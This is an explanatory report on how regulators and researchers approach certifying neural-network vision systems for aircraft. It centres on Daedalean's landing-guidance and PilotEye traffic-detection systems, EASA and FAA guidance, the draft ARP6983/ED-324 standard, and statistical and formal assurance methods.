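Proof and related methods can also check a system's behavior over a whole encounter. In work by Bak and Tran that the consortium cites, the collision-avoidance networks switched their advice from a gentle left turn to a hard right turn a few seconds before a near-collision. A likely cause is that the system represents direction as an angle that jumps from 180° to −180° when the other aircraft crosses the line directly behind the drone, even though that aircraft has hardly moved. This fault would not show up in the average error, which could still be small.

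Engineers find it hard even to state what they should prove about the landing system. They can write rules about the inputs to the collision-avoidance networks because each is a distance, an angle or a speed, but no such rule can define which images contain a runway. They can prove that a network gives nearly the same answer for a recorded image and slight variations of it. They still need a human label to know whether that answer is right, because the network may mistake a river for a runway in all of those images.

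Testing on held-out images is the only practical way to estimate how often a landing network is wrong in normal service. Formal proof is better suited to ruling out sudden changes in the network's output when the image barely changes. EASA likewise concluded from MLEAP that formal methods can be used to check stability but are still limited in scale.

### Studies with public runway images

Outside researchers can test similar landing systems with LARD, a public dataset of runway images that Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* uses LARD to study the network that finds the runway, a component that the FAA study's guarantee did not cover.

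The researchers trained two standard detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on 2,315 images, some of them real. The detectors scored 97% and 98% by the usual measure, which requires only enough overlap between the predicted box and the true one. But a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can disrupt the later steps of a landing system. When the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway, both scores fell to about 1%.

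They then used conformal prediction to widen the boxes, allowing a failure rate of 30%. Because any of the four sides can fall short, the method allows each side a quarter of that rate, or 7.5%. With 1,000 images set aside for calibration, the margin for each side would be the 926th smallest error on that side.

The widened boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, against a target of 70%. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the version. Coverage exceeded the target partly because the method assumes the worst case, in which no two sides ever fall short in the same image.

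This demonstrates the method, but a 30% failure rate is too high for landing. At six images a second, part of the runway would lie outside the box almost twice a second. To reduce the rate to one in 10,000, engineers would need about 40,000 calibration images, because each of the box's four sides could then fail in only one image in 40,000.

Valentin and colleagues add a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs can test whether they are consistent. Runway corners allow a similar test because four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If one corner is badly wrong, usually no position and orientation fit all eight coordinates well, and the system can reject the result. Daedalean's extractor outputs only six numbers, so there are no extra ones for this test. The check would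 not help if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, because those corners would be perfectly consistent with one another.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares this kind of consistency check with other monitors and tests several of them on runway detection. Some monitors reject uncertain outputs, while others look for boxes with an implausible shape or objects that flicker in and out of view. The paper's operating conditions include descent angles from 2.2° to 3.8°. Daedalean's approaches to Sebastian (4°) and Melbourne (8°) were both steeper, so good results under these conditions would be weak evidence of performance on those approaches.

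## What the regulators accepted, what they left open, and how far the products got

Within two years, EASA adopted the main concepts from its work with Daedalean in its own guidance. In 2026 it was still drafting the rules that would turn them into a general means of compliance (evidence that a regulator agrees is enough to meet a requirement). By then the FAA had agreed a means of compliance for one small neural network from another company. Neither of Daedalean's camera systems is known to have been approved for use in aircraft.

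### How the joint reports entered EASA's guidance

In December 2021, EASA issued its first complete guidance on machine learning, a concept paper known as Issue 01. It covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and added Level 2, in which people and machines work together.

EASA arranged the learning assurance chapter of Issue 01 almost exactly like the W-shaped process, adding planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which conventional aviation software also needs. Both issues use Daedalean's landing system as the first worked example for aircraft. Issue 02 also includes an automatic taxiing system from a similar partnership with Boeing.

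EASA had therefore accepted the concept, but not the landing system's evidence. It said that the worked examples applied the guidelines only partially, and that following the guidelines does not guarantee approval. In both issues, EASA offered the text to applicants as a general-purpose tool until formal rules existed, but cautioned that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

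EASA suggests, where it can, how to meet an objective, but it calls these suggestions "anticipated" means of compliance. In 2021 it expected certification projects and industry standards to help complete them. By 2024 it also expected help from research, particularly the MLEAP project.

The concept papers can still affect a real project. When the existing rules do not settle a question about a design, EASA can address it in a Certification Review Item, a document specific to that project, and refer there to the objectives in the concept paper. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA had already done this for several early applicants. In 2025 they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. They also urge regulators to publish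 more detailed documents of this kind for common uses of AI, because other companies cannot otherwise tell what evidence EASA will want.

### What EASA asks developers to show

In a draft of Issue 01 quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on unseen operational data. The finished guidance divides this problem into numbered objectives. The table lists those most relevant to Daedalean's work, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them.

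| Objective | What the developer has to do |
| --- | --- |
| DM-07, DM-08 | Check the data against stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose measures of performance and test the model on independent data that reflect operation |
| LM-03 | Identify the computers and software used for training, and qualify them if the approval relies on them |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalization bounds |
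| LM-06 | Document every change made in moving the model to the aircraft's computer, and show that its behaviour does not get worse |

In the second joint report, Cima and colleagues suggested that thorough tests of the final network might reduce the need to qualify training software such as TensorFlow. Objective LM-03 largely settles this question. EASA requires qualification only if the developer uses the training environment's reliability as part of the evidence. It prefers developers to rely on that environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed model that will be used in flight.

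Objective LM-06 is harder to interpret. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, so some outputs will get worse even if the average error stays the same. If a converted network has the same average error but is two metres less accurate at one runway, a developer could argue either way about whether its behaviour has degraded. The sensible reading is that the converted network must still meet all its requirements, including those for particular parts of the domain. If the chip changes, the developer must also analyse which objectives it has to meet again. This is a burden for products like Daedalean's, because an aircraft outlasts several generations of chips.

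EASA separates a learned component's operational design domain from the conditions in which the whole system operates. The landing system has to work at airports in daylight. The runway extractor receives only a small crop of the image, so its conditions include the brightness and sharpness of that crop. EASA leaves it to the developer to translate one set of conditions into the other, which is the difficulty Werner identified.

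The data objectives have a similar gap. EASA doesn't specify how many parameters to use or how many intervals to divide them into, so an applicant and a regulator have to agree on the resulting cells before they can interpret a figure like the landing system's 70% coverage.

Monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs is less settled than the other subjects. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors, formal methods and automatic generation of test data among emerging techniques whose acceptability as means of compliance is still under study. EASA also expects systems to record data in service to help investigate accidents and check that the system remains safe to use. The recordings could also reveal gradual changes in operating conditions.

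### Whether a numerical bound is required

EASA asks for a numerical bound in Objective LM-04 of its non-binding guidance, but sets no general limit on how large the bound may be. The objective has the effect of a requirement only if EASA and an applicant adopt it for a project.

Without a limit on the bound, very weak evidence can meet the objective. With 100 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, at 99% confidence, that a network's true rate of misread runways is at most 15 percentage points above the measured one. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.5 points. Both are quantifiable generalization bounds, but only the second could support a claim that a network misreads fewer than 5% of runways. The limit has to come from each system's safety assessment. Dalla Corte's proposal is an attempt to supply one for components whose worst failure is classified as major.

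Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants typically meet LM-04 with extensive tests on varied data and theoretical analyses, such as complexity measures, to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs", although no generalization bound can show that. They also expected MLEAP to find practical ways to meet LM-04. Given MLEAP's results, testing on held-out data remains the practical way to measure how well networks that process images generalize.

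EASA shows no sign of having dropped the objective. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other questions, how they verify that a model performs well enough and has the necessary "generalisation and robustness properties". The paper mentions no numerical bound, but it is a four-page introduction for authorities new to the subject, so the omission proves little.

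### No learned components at the two highest levels

According to a statement that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, EASA will at first accept only learned components that are below design assurance levels A and B and are trained offline on examples with correct answers. Both of Daedalean's systems are trained this way, but the limit on levels rules out some of their intended uses.

The advisory landing system is within the limit because it needs level C for guidance, but the autonomous version, which Balduzzi and colleagues placed at level A, exceeds it. For the traffic system, eligibility also depends on the type of aircraft. An unannounced loss of detection can be hazardous even with a pilot on board, so the same network could be eligible in a light single-engine aeroplane, where it would need level C, but not in a commuter aeroplane, where it would need level B.

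EASA also does not let a developer assign a learned component a lower level, such as D, simply because it is part of a larger system of conventional software. This matters for designs like the one by Paul and colleagues, in which three networks feed a function at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss whether an independent backup, such as radar, could justify a lower level for the network.

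The cap at level C makes sense because testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that usually go with the highest levels. But the FAA's scheme allows level C in the lightest aeroplanes even where a failure would be catastrophic, so the cap does not exclude learned components from every such case. Demonstrating the required rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour by testing alone would take about three million flight hours without a failure, so the safety assessment would have to rely on something other than the network.

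### From guidance to European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements will take effect in aviation through the aviation rules. EASA started a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, to add them to those rules. Its terms of reference cover the rules for pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground handling and drone traffic, as well as equipment on aircraft.

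EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness form a general framework for all of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, says EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second, and does not report that either has become a rule. A company seeking approval for a camera system at that time would still have had to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project.

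The consultation revealed a disagreement about how much of a learned system people must be able to understand. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Every network that Daedalean has built would be excluded if this means following the role of every weight. The traffic system could qualify if it means that developers must be able to trace a model to its data and pilots must be able to check its outputs, since the system shows the pilot an enlarged picture of each object.

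On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) explains that this version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also explores Level 3, where the human user may be far away or absent. Both camera systems have autonomous versions for that setting, but the joint reports could treat those versions only as illustrations. EASA mentions no change to the limit on assurance levels in its announcement. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the current phase of rulemaking and further exploration running until 2027.

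### The joint standard

Regulators usually accept a means of compliance for software by recognising an industry standard. In both the United States and Europe, that standard is DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. Like EASA, the committee restricts the first edition to supervised learning that ends before the model enters service, and to level C and below. It leaves human factors and information security for later. A first ballot at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments by April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

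ED-324 had missed that date, or was about to, when EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 still listed it among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's EUROCAE page had earlier given 31 December 2026 as the target. No published edition is known.

The draft adopts the W-shaped process and learning assurance, so Daedalean's ideas have reached the industry standard as well as EASA's guidance. It also introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and treats it as a single unit for assurance. The landing system's four extractor networks could form one constituent with the software that prepares their input. The developers would then have to show that the combined estimate meets its requirements, without making a separate claim for each network.

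Where developers draw the boundary of a constituent affects what the evidence covers. In Florida, a constituent that contained only the runway extractor would have left out the parts where the known failures began, though the established system standards would still apply to those parts. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers have to check whether the converted model is faithful to the trained one after integration, because they cannot check this by testing each item of hardware or software alone.

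The committee treats a finished model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A network with a known error rate can still count as correct, because the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. If the requirement allows a network to misread 3% of runways, one that misreads 2% is correct. The safety assessment has to address the danger of the remaining errors by setting the threshold low enough.

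Both regulators have reservations about the draft, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA is mainly worried about the timetable, because it wants the standard to support the rules that the AI Act requires. It also wants the standard to reflect practice across a wide range of projects and to still apply to air traffic control as well as aircraft. The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more attention paid to the finished model.

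### The FAA's position

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA wants to keep existing processes wherever they work, begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and at first accept only "learned" models, which no longer change in service. The FAA settles new questions case by case in issue papers, the American counterpart of EASA's Certification Review Items.

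In one such case, Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, because the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA an account of the network's design and operating domain, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

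This is the clearest acceptance of a means of compliance for a neural network in these sources, though Cofer, a co-author, works for Collins. It is of limited help to Daedalean because Collins can presumably use the conventional algorithm to get the right altitude for as many test cases as it likes, whereas a person has to mark the runway in each test photograph. Level D is also less demanding than level C, which both of Daedalean's advisory systems need.

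The FAA has told industry in meetings that it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics of a trained model. The table compares these characteristics with what the FAA study supplied for the landing system. The FAA did not make this comparison.

| Characteristic | Evidence for the landing system |
| --- | --- |
| Precision: agreement with the right answers in the data | Errors on about 12,000 validation images |
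| Behaviour inside and outside the operating domain | Separate results for familiar and unfamiliar runways, and a rejection test with false runways |
| Expected error in use | Averages from the validation images, carried over to a hypothetical test set |
| Level of confidence | A one-in-ten-million chance that the bounds fail, if errors are normal and independent |
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | Blurring of image regions on approaches to three runways |
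| Completeness of the data | Images in about 70% of 1,000 cells |

The study has something for every row, which is a good sign for the method, but it mostly lacks requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues did not state in advance how large an error, how much sensitivity or how many empty cells would be unacceptable, so the landing system could not pass or fail. They were studying a prototype, and an applicant for certification would have to set these limits.

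The FAA's objection to the draft standard suggests that following the European process will not be enough to satisfy the agency. The objection is reasonable, because only measurements of the finished network show how it behaves. But the W-shaped process includes such measurements, so the regulators differ less in the kinds of evidence they want than in how much weight they give to each.

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that applicants may have to do the certification work twice, which could make some products uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of findings under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU. They work for manufacturers and suppliers that would benefit from this, but a small company with one product would benefit too.

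Paul and colleagues reported that in mid-2026 the FAA was still considering its general method. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 American research project, also mentions uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### PilotEye's application

PilotEye, the traffic detector that Daedalean developed with Avidyne, was the product closest to approval. Avidyne (2021) announced in July 2021 that the two companies were developing, manufacturing and certifying it together. In December 2021, the month EASA published Issue 01, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft model. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. Avidyne led the application and was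 responsible for most of the hardware, while Daedalean supplied the networks and the configurable chip that runs them.

Next, in April 2022, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a Certification Review Item, according to a roadmap on Daedalean's website. This shows that both regulators had formally taken up the question of how to approve PilotEye's networks, but not that they had accepted Daedalean's answer. The roadmap lists certification of a specific product as the step still to come, and there is no known report of an agreed means of compliance like the one for Collins.

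Daedalean planned to have both traffic detection and landing guidance certified at level C in 2023, as aids to a pilot. It planned an upgrade to level B in 2024 so that the landing system could control the aircraft in an emergency. The upgrade conflicted with EASA's initial limit, and the first edition of the joint standard will not cover level B either.

Daedalean writes in *Behind the Scenes* that moving from level C to level A adds verification steps but leaves the implementation the same. That may be a fair description of conventional software, but it omits the main difficulty with neural networks, which is that nobody has worked out how to verify them at the higher levels.

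In May 2023, Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the target was still 2023, but that "due to the novelty of the system there is some risk to that". Avidyne had by then flown PilotEye for hundreds of hours and run thousands of hours of simulation. Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of video for its systems and extracted from it 1.2 million still images of some 7,000 encounters with other aircraft.

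A statistical guarantee depends more on the number of encounters than on the number of images. If all 1.2 million images were independent test data, Hoeffding's inequality would put the gap between measured and true error rates below about 0.14 percentage points, at 99% confidence. If each encounter counts as one independent sample, the margin is about 1.8 points. Even that figure is optimistic, because Daedalean used part of the collection for training and the same few aircraft may have been the targets in many encounters. The larger margin would not rule out an advisory system.

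Daedalean also tested PilotEye in the laboratory in hundreds of scenarios with different weather, positions and approaching aircraft. Some used simulated video, and others used real video that the company had altered to create a particular case. Like the rendered runways, these tests can fill gaps in the data but cannot replace tests on real images.

### Was PilotEye certified?

There is no known announcement from either company or either regulator that PilotEye was approved. In July 2025, Reed (2025) reported in *Avidyne Gets FAA Nod for Vantage 12 Cirrus Retrofit* that the FAA had approved an Avidyne cockpit display, rather than PilotEye, that can be fitted to more than 4,000 existing aircraft. The following month, Warwick described Daedalean as a developer of "certifiable" avionics in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*, which suggests that the company did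 not have a certified product.

The only hint of certification comes from a January 2026 press release by Daedalean's new owner, which refers to Daedalean's "certified, safety-critical perception and autonomy technologies" (Destinus, 2026). The phrase appears in the standard company description at the end, which names no certificate, aircraft model or authority. Schwinn had expected PilotEye to be the first approved product of its type, and both companies would have had good reason to publicise that. PilotEye was therefore most likely still uncertified when Destinus acquired Daedalean.

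Neither the companies nor the regulators have published a reason for the delay. Schwinn named only novelty as a cause, which is plausible because Avidyne applied before there was a finished standard or a settled means of compliance. The applicant and two regulators therefore had to work out the method during the project. The limit on assurance levels was not the obstacle, because PilotEye aimed at level C. But the detector's performance, the hardware or a shortage of money could also have delayed PilotEye, and there is not enough public information to distinguish between these causes. It is unclear whether Avidyne's application is still open.

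### Daedalean's sale and the two systems

On 5 August 2025, Destinus announced it would buy Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, or about $225 million, in cash and shares, as Tech.eu's *UAV Destinus acquires Daedalean in $225M deal to boost AI capabilities* (2025) reports. It completed the purchase in January 2026. Destinus began in 2021 by developing hypersonic aircraft, then turned to uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers. According to Warwick, Ukraine was already using Destinus's Ruta cruise missile.

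Destinus says Daedalean's staff and technology will continue to support civil aviation, including assistance for pilots. Its military plans are much more specific and include navigating without satellite signals, guiding interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordinating drone swarms. None of these uses requires the EASA and FAA approvals that Daedalean had spent years preparing for. Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, became head of military programmes at Destinus. The announcement mentions neither PilotEye nor the landing system.

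The landing system seems never to have got as far as PilotEye. Daedalean's roadmap gives a planned date for the landing system but no application. *Behind the Scenes* presents PilotEye as the first product and a model for later ones. The last known flights with landing guidance were on the Eclipse 550 in 2024.

Work on similar systems has continued elsewhere. EASA still listed visual traffic detection and visual landing among its examples of AI in aviation in Waller's slides of November 2025. In France, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues cite the FAA study in *LARD 2.0* (2025) as a sign of the growing interest in landing by camera. Their group chose runway detection as a test case for certification methods, in line with EASA's guidance and the work on the joint standard, and needed public data for it. The second version of their LARD dataset has 115,259 images of about 980 runways, while Daedalean's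 real images cover 14 airports. The number of runways matters most for a claim about unfamiliar runways, so this is a great improvement, but all the LARD images are synthetic and show the runways in the best weather.
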